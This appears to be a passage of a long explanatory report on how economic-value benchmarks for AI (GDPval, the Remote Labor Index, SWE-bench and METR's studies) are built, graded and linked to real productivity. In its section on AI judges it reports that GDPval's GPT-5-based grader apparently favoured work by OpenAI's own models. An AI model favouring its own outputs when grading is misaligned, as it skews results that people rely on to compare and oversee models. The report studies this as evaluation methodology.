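Wan and colleagues first searched about 4.5 million public conversations between people and chatbots for requests that match these activities. Only 143 activities, or 6.9%, had at least 50 suitable requests. They estimate that even a far more expensive search would have covered no more than 38.6% of the activities, because people don't yet ask chatbots about most kinds of work, at least in public datasets.

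For the rest, a language model invents the requests. GPT-5-mini plays a worker with a job title, an employer and some years of experience, and an "interviewer" asks for a prompt that saved the worker nearly all of the time a given task takes. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then checks whether someone in that job would really do this and whether the request contains enough information to answer. If the request fails, the interviewer asks for a prompt that saved a little less time, and repeats this until one passes. Without this procedure, the models mostly rephrased the task description.

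The method is cheap. Wan and colleagues put the cost of at least 50 requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations at under $1,000, and the cost of GDPval's own tasks at more than $500,000. They calculated the second figure by multiplying 1,320 tasks by five reviews per task, 109 minutes per review and the average wage, which gives about $566,000. This leaves out the time experts spent writing the tasks, and the 109 minutes is the time taken to grade finished work, not to review a draft task. Wan and colleagues have low to medium confidence in the estimate and think the true cost was probably higher.

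To test whether its cheap tasks can replace GDPval's expensive ones, EconEvals compared how the two sets rank AI models within the same occupation. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. In most comparisons, EconEvals predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general ability tests did, though some results were not statistically significant. This is respectable for a test that costs about 500 times less, but it only shows that one proxy partly predicts another. The models also ranked much the same from one activity to the next, so part of the agreement may come from general ability.

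AI models are used in almost every stage of EconEvals, which makes shared blind spots likely. One model generates the worker and the request, another approves it, and an AI judge compares the answers with those of a reference model. If all of them share an error about what a court clerk does, nothing in the process will correct it. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, came first in 35 of the 37 real-data benchmarks that had a clear winner, ahead of the larger commercial models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may be better at such requests, or the AI judge may favor its style. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval has better data and requires finished products, while their own tasks stay close to what a chatbot can answer in text.

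They also use simulated workers to estimate how much time AI could save. Each simulated worker divides a task into steps, estimates how long each step takes, sees an AI model's answer to a request, and then estimates the time saved on each step. By this estimate, in 46.6% of occupations, current models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. An older method, in which a model rates each task against a fixed list of AI abilities, gives 68.7%.

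For a restaurant host who takes reservations, for example, the older method gives a saving of 80–100%. The simulated worker gives a saving of no more than 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's booking system can do little more than draft messages. The lower estimate seems more sensible, but no real host timed the steps.

### Tasks that are too tidy

Coverage shows which kinds of work a benchmark includes, but not whether its tasks resemble that work as people do it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, compares three benchmarks: GDPval; the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects; and Mercor's APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

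In all three, the AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. It can't ask what the client meant, show a draft or respond to criticism. The tasks also lack the company policies and plans that an employee must consider. The designers removed private and proprietary information, which may have made the data simpler. GDPval supplies only the files needed for a task, whereas a real employee would first have to find, for example, the right price list among several old ones.

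APEX-Agents is less tidy because Mercor, its developer, added duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. The best model in February 2026 scored 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The mess can't explain the whole difference, because Mercor also used language models to help make the tasks harder, gave the agents no web access and graded the work differently.

Patwardhan and colleagues isolated the effect better in their own experiment. They cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with the launch results.

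Writing instructions as detailed as GDPval's is often a substantial part of the job. For example, when a manager asks why sales fell in March, somebody still has to decide which figures to compare. This is true even if workers normally receive instructions that detailed. The experts who graded the work said that 89% of the prompts were about as specific as those they would get on the job, and OpenAI has since described the tasks as "well‑specified" when announcing a new model.

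A task can also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set at a date that has passed. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

Brand and Burnham still expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks rise. They think AI that scores high would change office jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. They do not think high scores would mean AI could take over whole jobs.

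The break-even rule can include the time spent on delegating. In GDPval's figures, a professional's time costs about $54 an hour. If an employee has to spend an hour writing instructions that a human colleague wouldn't have needed, the cost of each attempt rises from $87 to about $140, and the break-even win rate rises from 24% to 39%. GPT-5's win rate was also 39%, so that hour would have eliminated the saving from using the model.

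## Who decides whether the work is good enough to be paid for?

A client who pays a freelancer has decided that the work is worth the money. A benchmark has no client, so its designers use trained evaluators, working professionals, AI judges, checklists or automatic tests instead. The choice can change a score by a factor of two or three.

Even a careful grader judges only the work, while a buyer considers the work and its price together. Suppose a café owner values a professional's logo at $800 and can buy it for $600, a gain of $200. An AI's cruder logo is worth only $300 to her but costs $20, so she gains $280. She would choose the AI's logo, although a grader comparing the two on quality would mark it as worse.

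### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to get as close as they could to a client's verdict. Their benchmark (RLI) contains 240 projects worth about $144,000 in total, including animations, 3D models, floor plans, music and video games. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers commissioned a few others and got a few dozen from people who had published their work online. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5.

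The agent receives the brief and the input files, and hands in its work without asking questions. An evaluator then compares the result with what the professional delivered and picks one of three verdicts:

- A reasonable client would not accept the AI's work.
- The AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- A reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and it is better than the professional's.

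Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which it is. Evaluators have about 20 minutes, must justify their verdict in writing, and may stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. They forgive small flaws in the AI's work if the professional's has similar ones.

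Asking evaluators to think like a reasonable client should limit the influence of personal taste. But the scale has no clear place for work that is worse than the professional's but still acceptable. Such work may be common, as it was among GPT-5's losses in GDPval. The automation rate therefore probably leaves out some work that clients would have bought, especially at a lower price.

The choice of projects also lowers the rate. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would reveal little about progress. This makes sense for a test meant to last, but it means an automation rate of 10% doesn't imply that AI can do 10% of freelance work.

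A second measure, dollars earned, adds up what the professionals charged for the projects on which the AI's work was accepted, though, as in SWE-Lancer, nobody paid the agents. At launch in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. It earned $1,720, about 1.2% of the total for all projects, because those six were cheaper than average. GPT-5 earned $1,180 from four projects, while Grok 4 earned only $858 from five.

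Every agent failed nearly every project, so the automation rate is too coarse to show some differences between them. The researchers therefore also compared agents with each other. Evaluators saw two agents' work on the same project and decided which was closer to being acceptable. These judgments were converted into Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. With the professionals' score set at 1,000, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so Manus should win about 64% of comparisons between the two.

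### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Automation rates have risen quickly since then. In mid-2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Evaluators had judged only 218 of the test's 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before they could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

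The Center for AI Safety, which developed the RLI with Scale AI, has since replaced that figure with 15.8% in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, so three of the missing 22 must have passed. Fable 5 also leads the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, which doesn't list newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Scale Labs publishes no margins of error. The intervals below treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work.

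| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2–5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3–7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8–10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5–12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8–21.0% |

The rise from Manus to Fable 5 is far too large to be luck, but better models may not account for all of it. The first agents had a spending limit of $30 per project, and most ran with a default time limit of one hour. Brand and Burnham thought the early setup probably understated what models could do. The three newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer because both used this setup, though Fable 5 had a limit of $150 per project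 and Opus 4.8 had $50. Fable 5 costs more per token, so it needed a larger budget to finish.

An automation rate alone doesn't show whether an agent is worth trying, because the client also pays to run it and check its work. The average project costs about $600, so a 15.8% chance of acceptable work saves a client about $95 per attempt on average. If a Fable 5 run cost the full $150 allowed, the client would lose money even if checking the work were free. Most runs cost less than that, and a client who knew which projects suited the model could do much better.

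On the RLI, the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with project length, whereas in GDPval, models did worse on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety explains that models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

### How often do human graders agree?

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This doesn't show that the evaluators can recognize good work, because nearly all the work was unacceptable then. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would both reject a project 94.1% of the time (0.97²) and both accept it 0.1% of the time (0.03²), so they would agree about 94% of the time.

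The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every piece of AI work that the evaluators had accepted. Two of them also re-judged 50 randomly chosen pieces and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. With no errors in 50 checks, the true rate of wrongful rejection is probably below 5.8%. However, the best agent's measured automation rate at the time was 2.5%, so even an error rate below 5.8% could mean that its true automation rate was several points higher.

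In GDPval the contest between AI and professionals was much closer. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each expert's verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores *H*₁ and *H*₂, they defined agreement as:

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

A win and a tie therefore count as half agreement. The average was 71%, whereas two people flipping coins would get 50%. Choosing between two decent reports is harder than rejecting a corrupted video file, so the lower agreement doesn't mean GDPval's experts are worse judges than the RLI's evaluators. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the RLI to fall as AI work improves.

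GDPval's graders disagree enough to make any single verdict uncertain. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, they judged GPT-5's version better in 23% of their ratings. To reduce this noise, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each task three times and had three experts grade each attempt.

However, averaging can't remove a preference that most experts share. The comparisons were blind, but the experts may have guessed which work was the AI's, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. An expert who distrusts AI could have marked such work down.

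Experts may also put more weight on appearance than a customer would. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how GDPval and the RLI get experts to think like a paying customer instead of reacting to superficial features. Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked first when GDPval launched, did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A buyer who needed a reliable tax calculation might have preferred GPT-5.

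Human grading is slow as well. Each RLI verdict takes 11.4 minutes and each project gets three, so judging one agent on the whole benchmark takes about 137 hours. GDPval used nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour, for a total of about 2,000 hours per model. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to let an AI do the grading.

### When an AI is the judge

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI that opens and inspects both the AI's work and the professional's, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated the judge on work from four older agents. Humans had accepted 3.3% of that work, so the researchers set the judge's threshold to accept about the same share. They then used the judge on two newer models.

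| Agent | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older agents | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results, with an overstatement of about three times for GPT-5.5 and two and a half times for Opus 4.8.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the judge's poor use of professional software. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes. Today's agents are bad at using such software, so a judge built from one has the same weakness as the agents it grades.

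Calibration could not fix this because it only matched the total. A judge can accept 3% of the older agents' work and still accept the wrong pieces. If newer models produce more work that looks good, a judge that relies on appearance will accept more of it, whether or not it is sound. The surrogate index has the same weakness when new data differ from old. Dividing the judge's figure by a constant wouldn't help either, because the overstatement varied between groups of agents.

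The judge was better at ranking the models. Its order had a correlation of 0.90 with the human order, so the Center for AI Safety considers it useful for tracking relative progress. But the judge also got the distances between models wrong. Humans accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's, while the judge accepted only 5% more, so someone relying on the judge to choose between the two would have thought them nearly equal.

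Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access and processed sounds other than speech poorly.

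The rate of agreement between two graders doesn't show whether one of them is biased. Suppose an AI judge and a human grader compare a model's work with a professional's 1,000 times, with no ties, and agree 66% of the time. If the AI judge favors the model in 170 of the 340 disagreements and the professional in 170, the errors cancel and the model's win rate is correct. If it favors the model in 240 and the professional in 100, the win rate is 14 points too high.

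GDPval's grader shows signs of such a bias. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts when it graded work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. Good pieces of work are also harder to tell apart, which lowers agreement even among people, so favoritism may not explain the whole drop.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses an AI judge only to rank them. In its version of GDPval, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares the work of two models at a time. Brand and Burnham note that this comparison doesn't include the professional's work, so the scores can't show how close any model is to a professional.

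### Checklists and automatic tests

An AI can judge work more easily with a rubric, a list of specific things that the work must contain. It can then check smaller points, such as whether a company valuation uses the right tax rate and arrives at the right total, instead of deciding whether a client would be satisfied. In APEX-Agents, an AI checks the work against each fact in the rubric. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable because the facts are fairly objective.

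Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for the RLI but abandoned them because an animation, for example, could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. This was a particular problem in design work, where it is hard to write down what makes a result good.

Averaging rubric scores can also make work look more useful than it is. Suppose a report has ten essential items and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. Its average score is 95%, but if the errors are independent, only about 60% of its reports (0.95¹⁰) have all ten right. A client who needs all ten would reject the other 40%. To estimate how much of the work clients would accept, an evaluator should measure the share of reports that pass every essential item.

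For software, an evaluator can use automatic tests, as SWE-Lancer does. These tests cost almost nothing to repeat, and their results don't depend on a grader's fatigue or on how confidently a model explains its work. SWE-bench Verified grades its 500 programming problems this way. Each problem describes a fault that has since been fixed in a real open-source project, and a model passes if the tests succeed after its changes.

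OpenAI warns that tests may reject correct solutions, because programmers wrote many of them to confirm one particular fix. Tests can also accept faulty work, since they check only what the programmer thought to check.

### Would the project have accepted the code?

In an open-source project, the maintainers' verdict on a piece of work is close to a customer's. They review every proposed change, known as a pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the official code. They have to maintain the code they accept, so they care about more than whether the tests pass.

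METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 problems, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They were not told which were which.

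The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of these had once been good enough. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

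Based on METR's counts, the models' changes passed the tests about 56% of the time on average, and the maintainers would have merged about 21% of the changes, or roughly 31% after the adjustment. The adjustment depends on just 47 human changes, so the true merge rate for human changes could plausibly be as low as 55% or as high as 81%. The gap between tests and maintainers would still be large, at about 18 points with the low rate and 30 with the high one.

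Some rejections were about style, such as code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the change, despite passing the tests, broke something else or did not solve the problem. Newer Claude models had fewer serious failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a larger share of their rejections were about style. This matters to a company because an employee can tidy up working code in minutes, while code that only appears to work may cost more than it saves.

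Maintainers might be too strict, so METR also asked how far each change had come towards being mergeable and counted every change above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human changes met this lenient standard, but the models' scores were again only about half their test scores.

However, the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually revises a change after the maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems, and doesn't claim that the models can't produce mergeable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may be different today.

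In a 2025 comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, against about 17 in the 2026 study. The 2026 results are more reliable because the reviewers were maintainers and did not know who had written the code, but small fixes may be easier than the work programmers spend most of their time on.

METR also found weak evidence that the gap is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference or a large one in either direction.

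### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human verdicts

An evaluator can correct for an AI judge's bias without thousands of hours of human grading. People grade a small sample of the work, and the evaluator uses the difference between their grades and the AI judge's to correct the judge's figure for all the work. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Suppose an AI judge accepts 40% of 1,000 pieces of work. People and the judge then both grade another 100 pieces, drawn at random from the same source. The judge accepts 40 of them and the people accept 16. The judge's rate is 24 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 40% − 24% = 16%.

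In this example, the correction removes the bias but gives a less precise estimate than the 100 human verdicts alone. Both estimates are 16%, but the standard error is about 4.5 points with the corrected judge and 3.7 with only the human verdicts. The judge disagrees with people so often that giving it full weight makes the estimate noisier.

The solution is to give the judge less weight. Let *H* be the share that people accept in the small sample, *J*<sub>small</sub> the share that the judge accepts in the same sample, and *J*<sub>large</sub> the share it accepts among the 1,000. With a weight *λ* between 0 and 1:

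estimate = *H* + *λ* × (*J*<sub>large</sub> − *J*<sub>small</sub>)

The term in brackets corrects for an unlucky sample. If the judge had accepted 50 of the 100 pieces but only 40% of the 1,000, the small sample probably contained unusually good work, and the human figure should come down a little. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. The best weight is:

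*λ* = Cov(*H*, *J*) / (Var(*J*) × (1 + *n*/*N*))

Here Cov(*H*, *J*) measures how much human and AI verdicts on the same piece vary together, Var(*J*) is the variance of the AI verdicts, *n* is 100 and *N* is 1,000. In the example, *λ* = 0.096 / (0.24 × 1.1), or about 0.36, and the standard error falls to about 3.2 points.

Without the AI judge, people would have to grade about 135 pieces to reach the same precision, so its 1,100 verdicts have saved only 35 human ones. Even an unlimited number of AI verdicts would save only 40. A cheap judge can replace many human graders only if it usually agrees with them about individual pieces of work.

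Choosing which work people grade can help more. In the example, people accepted nothing that the judge had rejected. If that were always true, they could use all 100 verdicts on work the judge had accepted. They would accept about 40 of the 100, which again gives 40% × 40% = 16%, but with a standard error of only about 2 points. However, the judge may sometimes reject good work, and the 60 rejected pieces in the small sample can't rule this out. Even if people would accept 4% or 5% of what the judge rejects, there is a fair chance that none would turn up among 60.

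METR's study used this design, with automatic tests as the cheap judge. Maintainers reviewed every AI change that passed the tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected the rest. To check this, METR also had them review 31 changes that had failed. These covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one of them. Correcting for this made little difference to the results.

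Whichever method an evaluator uses, the human verdicts must cover the same kind of work as the rest of the evaluation. The Center for AI Safety calibrated its judge with human verdicts on older agents' work, and the judge then failed on newer agents' work. Each new model therefore needs its own sample of human verdicts.

### What no grader can see

All these graders judge work when the AI hands it in, but some errors appear only later. A wrong measurement in a floor plan, for example, may go unnoticed until the kitchen cabinets don't fit. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects whose quality takes time to show, such as helping a website rise in search results, because nobody could have graded them immediately. For the remaining projects, a grader with 20 minutes can easily spot an eight-second video that should have lasted eight minutes, but is less likely to notice a subtle mistake in a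 polished spreadsheet. As the obvious failures disappear, hidden errors will probably make up a larger share of the flaws in AI work.

To find out whether AI makes more hidden mistakes than professionals do, an evaluator would have to track the work of both for months after delivery, and the proxy was meant to avoid that delay.

A grader also can't tell whether anyone still needs the work. Most of the RLI projects with a known date are from the past five years, and the benchmark assumes that a client wants each one. Demand has changed since then. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, finds that clients are changing what they ask freelancers for as AI use grows, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. If café owners now make their own logos with a chatbot, an agent could match every professional logo in the benchmark and still find few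 customers.

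## How well do proxy scores predict economic results?

A higher proxy score leads to profit only if people use the model, get more done with it, turn the extra work into products, and sell those products for more than they cost. Nobody has followed one set of models through all these steps, but researchers have studied each step, mostly among programmers, whose tools record much of what they do. The reported gains are usually smaller for measures closer to money.

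### From scores to use

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) compares GDPval scores with how the company's business customers use its models. OpenAI grouped GDPval's tasks by department, such as engineering or marketing, and measured how much GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5 in each. It then measured how fast each department had increased the share of its requests that went to frontier models, meaning OpenAI's large reasoning models. Departments with larger score gains tended to shift more of their requests, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments.

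Squaring the correlation gives 0.12, so the gains in score account for about 12% of the variation in the growth of use. Even that figure is very uncertain, because 19 departments are so few. To find the margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose standard error depends only on the number of departments *n*:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with standard error 1 / √(*n* − 3)

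*z* is 0.354, with a standard error of 0.25. Its 95% interval runs from −0.136 to 0.844, which converts to correlations from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. With the same correlation, OpenAI would have needed 34 departments to rule out a correlation of zero.

OpenAI compared different departments over the same period, so a general rise in AI use can't produce the correlation by itself. Measurement error probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If GDPval's 1,320 tasks were spread evenly, each department would have about 69 of them, and about 12 of the 220 public tasks, so a department's gain in score may be partly luck. If half the variation in the measured gains were noise, the measured correlation of 0.34 would imply a true correlation of about 0.34 / √0.5, or 0.48.

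But 0.34 could also be too high. A department where older models did badly has more room to improve its score. If its staff had rarely used frontier models, even a few more requests would be a large percentage increase. Its score and usage could then rise together even if nobody had noticed that the new model was better.

More use doesn't necessarily mean more value, either. Between late April and late November 2026, weekly requests to frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Some of the extra requests may be second attempts after a poor first answer, and an average per active user excludes people who gave up on the product. OpenAI also studied its own customers and has an interest in showing that better models attract more use, but it concludes only that benchmarks may help forecast use and that they leave out much of what drives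 it. This evidence is still more useful than the agreement between EconEvals and GDPval, which only links one test to another.

### From use to faster work

People who use a high-scoring model may still not work faster. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomized trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). In the trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

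The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet "earned" 42% of the money on offer in the public half of SWE-Lancer, so an employer who relied on that score might have expected a large speed-up. Becker and colleagues at METR instead found that AI slowed developers down. The two results are compatible because SWE-Lancer counts the jobs a model can finish alone, whereas METR's developers knew their code well and had to explain each task to the AI, wait for the result and check it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards.

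METR (2026) has since reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covers 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

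AI seems to have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up, but both later results are also consistent with no effect. METR thinks these results understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

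A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out the jobs where it helps most. If a developer has 100 jobs of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 80 of them and by 80% on the other 20, it saves her 20% overall. If she keeps those 20 jobs out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR therefore believes that AI helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

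Better models will make such trials harder to run, since fewer people will agree to work without AI. METR could randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of the most enthusiastic AI users would refuse to take part.

An experimenter can avoid some of this trouble by setting the tasks and comparing different models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or in a control group. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, translators worked 12.3% faster, got somewhat better grades and earned 16.1% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as skilled ones, so the same model can be worth much more to one employer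 than to another.

In a second study with the same title, Merali (2025) gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, which would add up to about a third over five years. The gains were larger for analysis than for agentic work, which requires the AI to use tools.

Both experiments relate people's speed to the scale or age of a model, not to its score on a benchmark, but they allow a rough comparison. The best win-or-tie rate on GDPval rose from 47.6% in September 2025 to the 74% that Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026. At Merali's rate, those five months of progress would have cut the time a worker spends on a task by about 3%. The tasks and models differ, but this suggests that a large jump in score can come with a small gain in speed.

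### Faster work and more valuable work

Even when AI makes people faster, they may spend the time saved on less important work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about how valuable they, their team or their managers would judge their work to be, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable with AI.

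AI can speed up work by more than it raises the work's value. Suppose an analyst spends 40 hours a week on reports that her employer values at $4,000. With AI, she finishes them in 20 hours and spends the other 20 building interactive charts. The charts would have taken her 80 hours by hand, but her employer values them at only $1,000, so she would never have made them without AI. She now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, which makes her three times as fast, but her work is worth only 1.25 times as much, $5,000 instead of $4,000.

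The value figures are probably too high as well. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were about their speed, gave lower estimates than any other group. The median respondent, looking back, put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in that trial. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimates may be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who find AI useful may have been more likely to answer.

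### From code to finished software

Software companies keep records that don't depend on anyone's memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

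The company reached that point in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and merged pull requests per engineer rose 2.3-fold. Some of this increase would have happened without AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that by April 2026 AI had raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. The developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so this estimate may partly reflect their enthusiasm. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, though He et al. think these understate an effect that grows with use.

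Developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces, which is one way to reach such a target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. He and colleagues stress that none of their checks shows what the added code accomplished.

The extra code also needed review. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, and the company made up the difference mainly with automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Gradual damage is harder to rule out, particularly since human maintainers in METR's merge study rejected many changes that had passed automated tests.

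The gain also depended heavily on the age of the code. Developers who adopted AI increased their output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but not by a statistically significant amount in older ones, where the estimate was 12%. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. A benchmark of small, self-contained programming tasks would not measure this difference.

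In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at whether the extra code led to more released software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone on a task the developer gives them.

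| Measure | Increase from autocomplete | Increase from interactive agents | All AI tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 1.3 times |

People might adopt a new tool just when they are about to get busy, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that contain no AI. New subscribers to one showed no lasting increase in commits, and new users of the other showed a 23% increase, far below the 109% for interactive AI agents. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the increase in coding. They could explain a larger share of the increase in releases, which is much smaller.

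The increase in releases also varied by tool. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code released 29% more software, while users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent showed almost no change. Claude Code may be better, or it may attract more skilled programmers.

Across all developers, including those who use little AI, the effect is much smaller. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a dataset covering 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has increased code contributions by only 3.6%.

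### The bottleneck

One explanation for the small rise in releases is that AI speeds up only part of the work. Let *f* be the share of the original time that went into coding, *k* the number of times faster coding has become, and *S* the resulting speed-up of the whole process. If the other stages take as long as before, then:

1/*S* = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*

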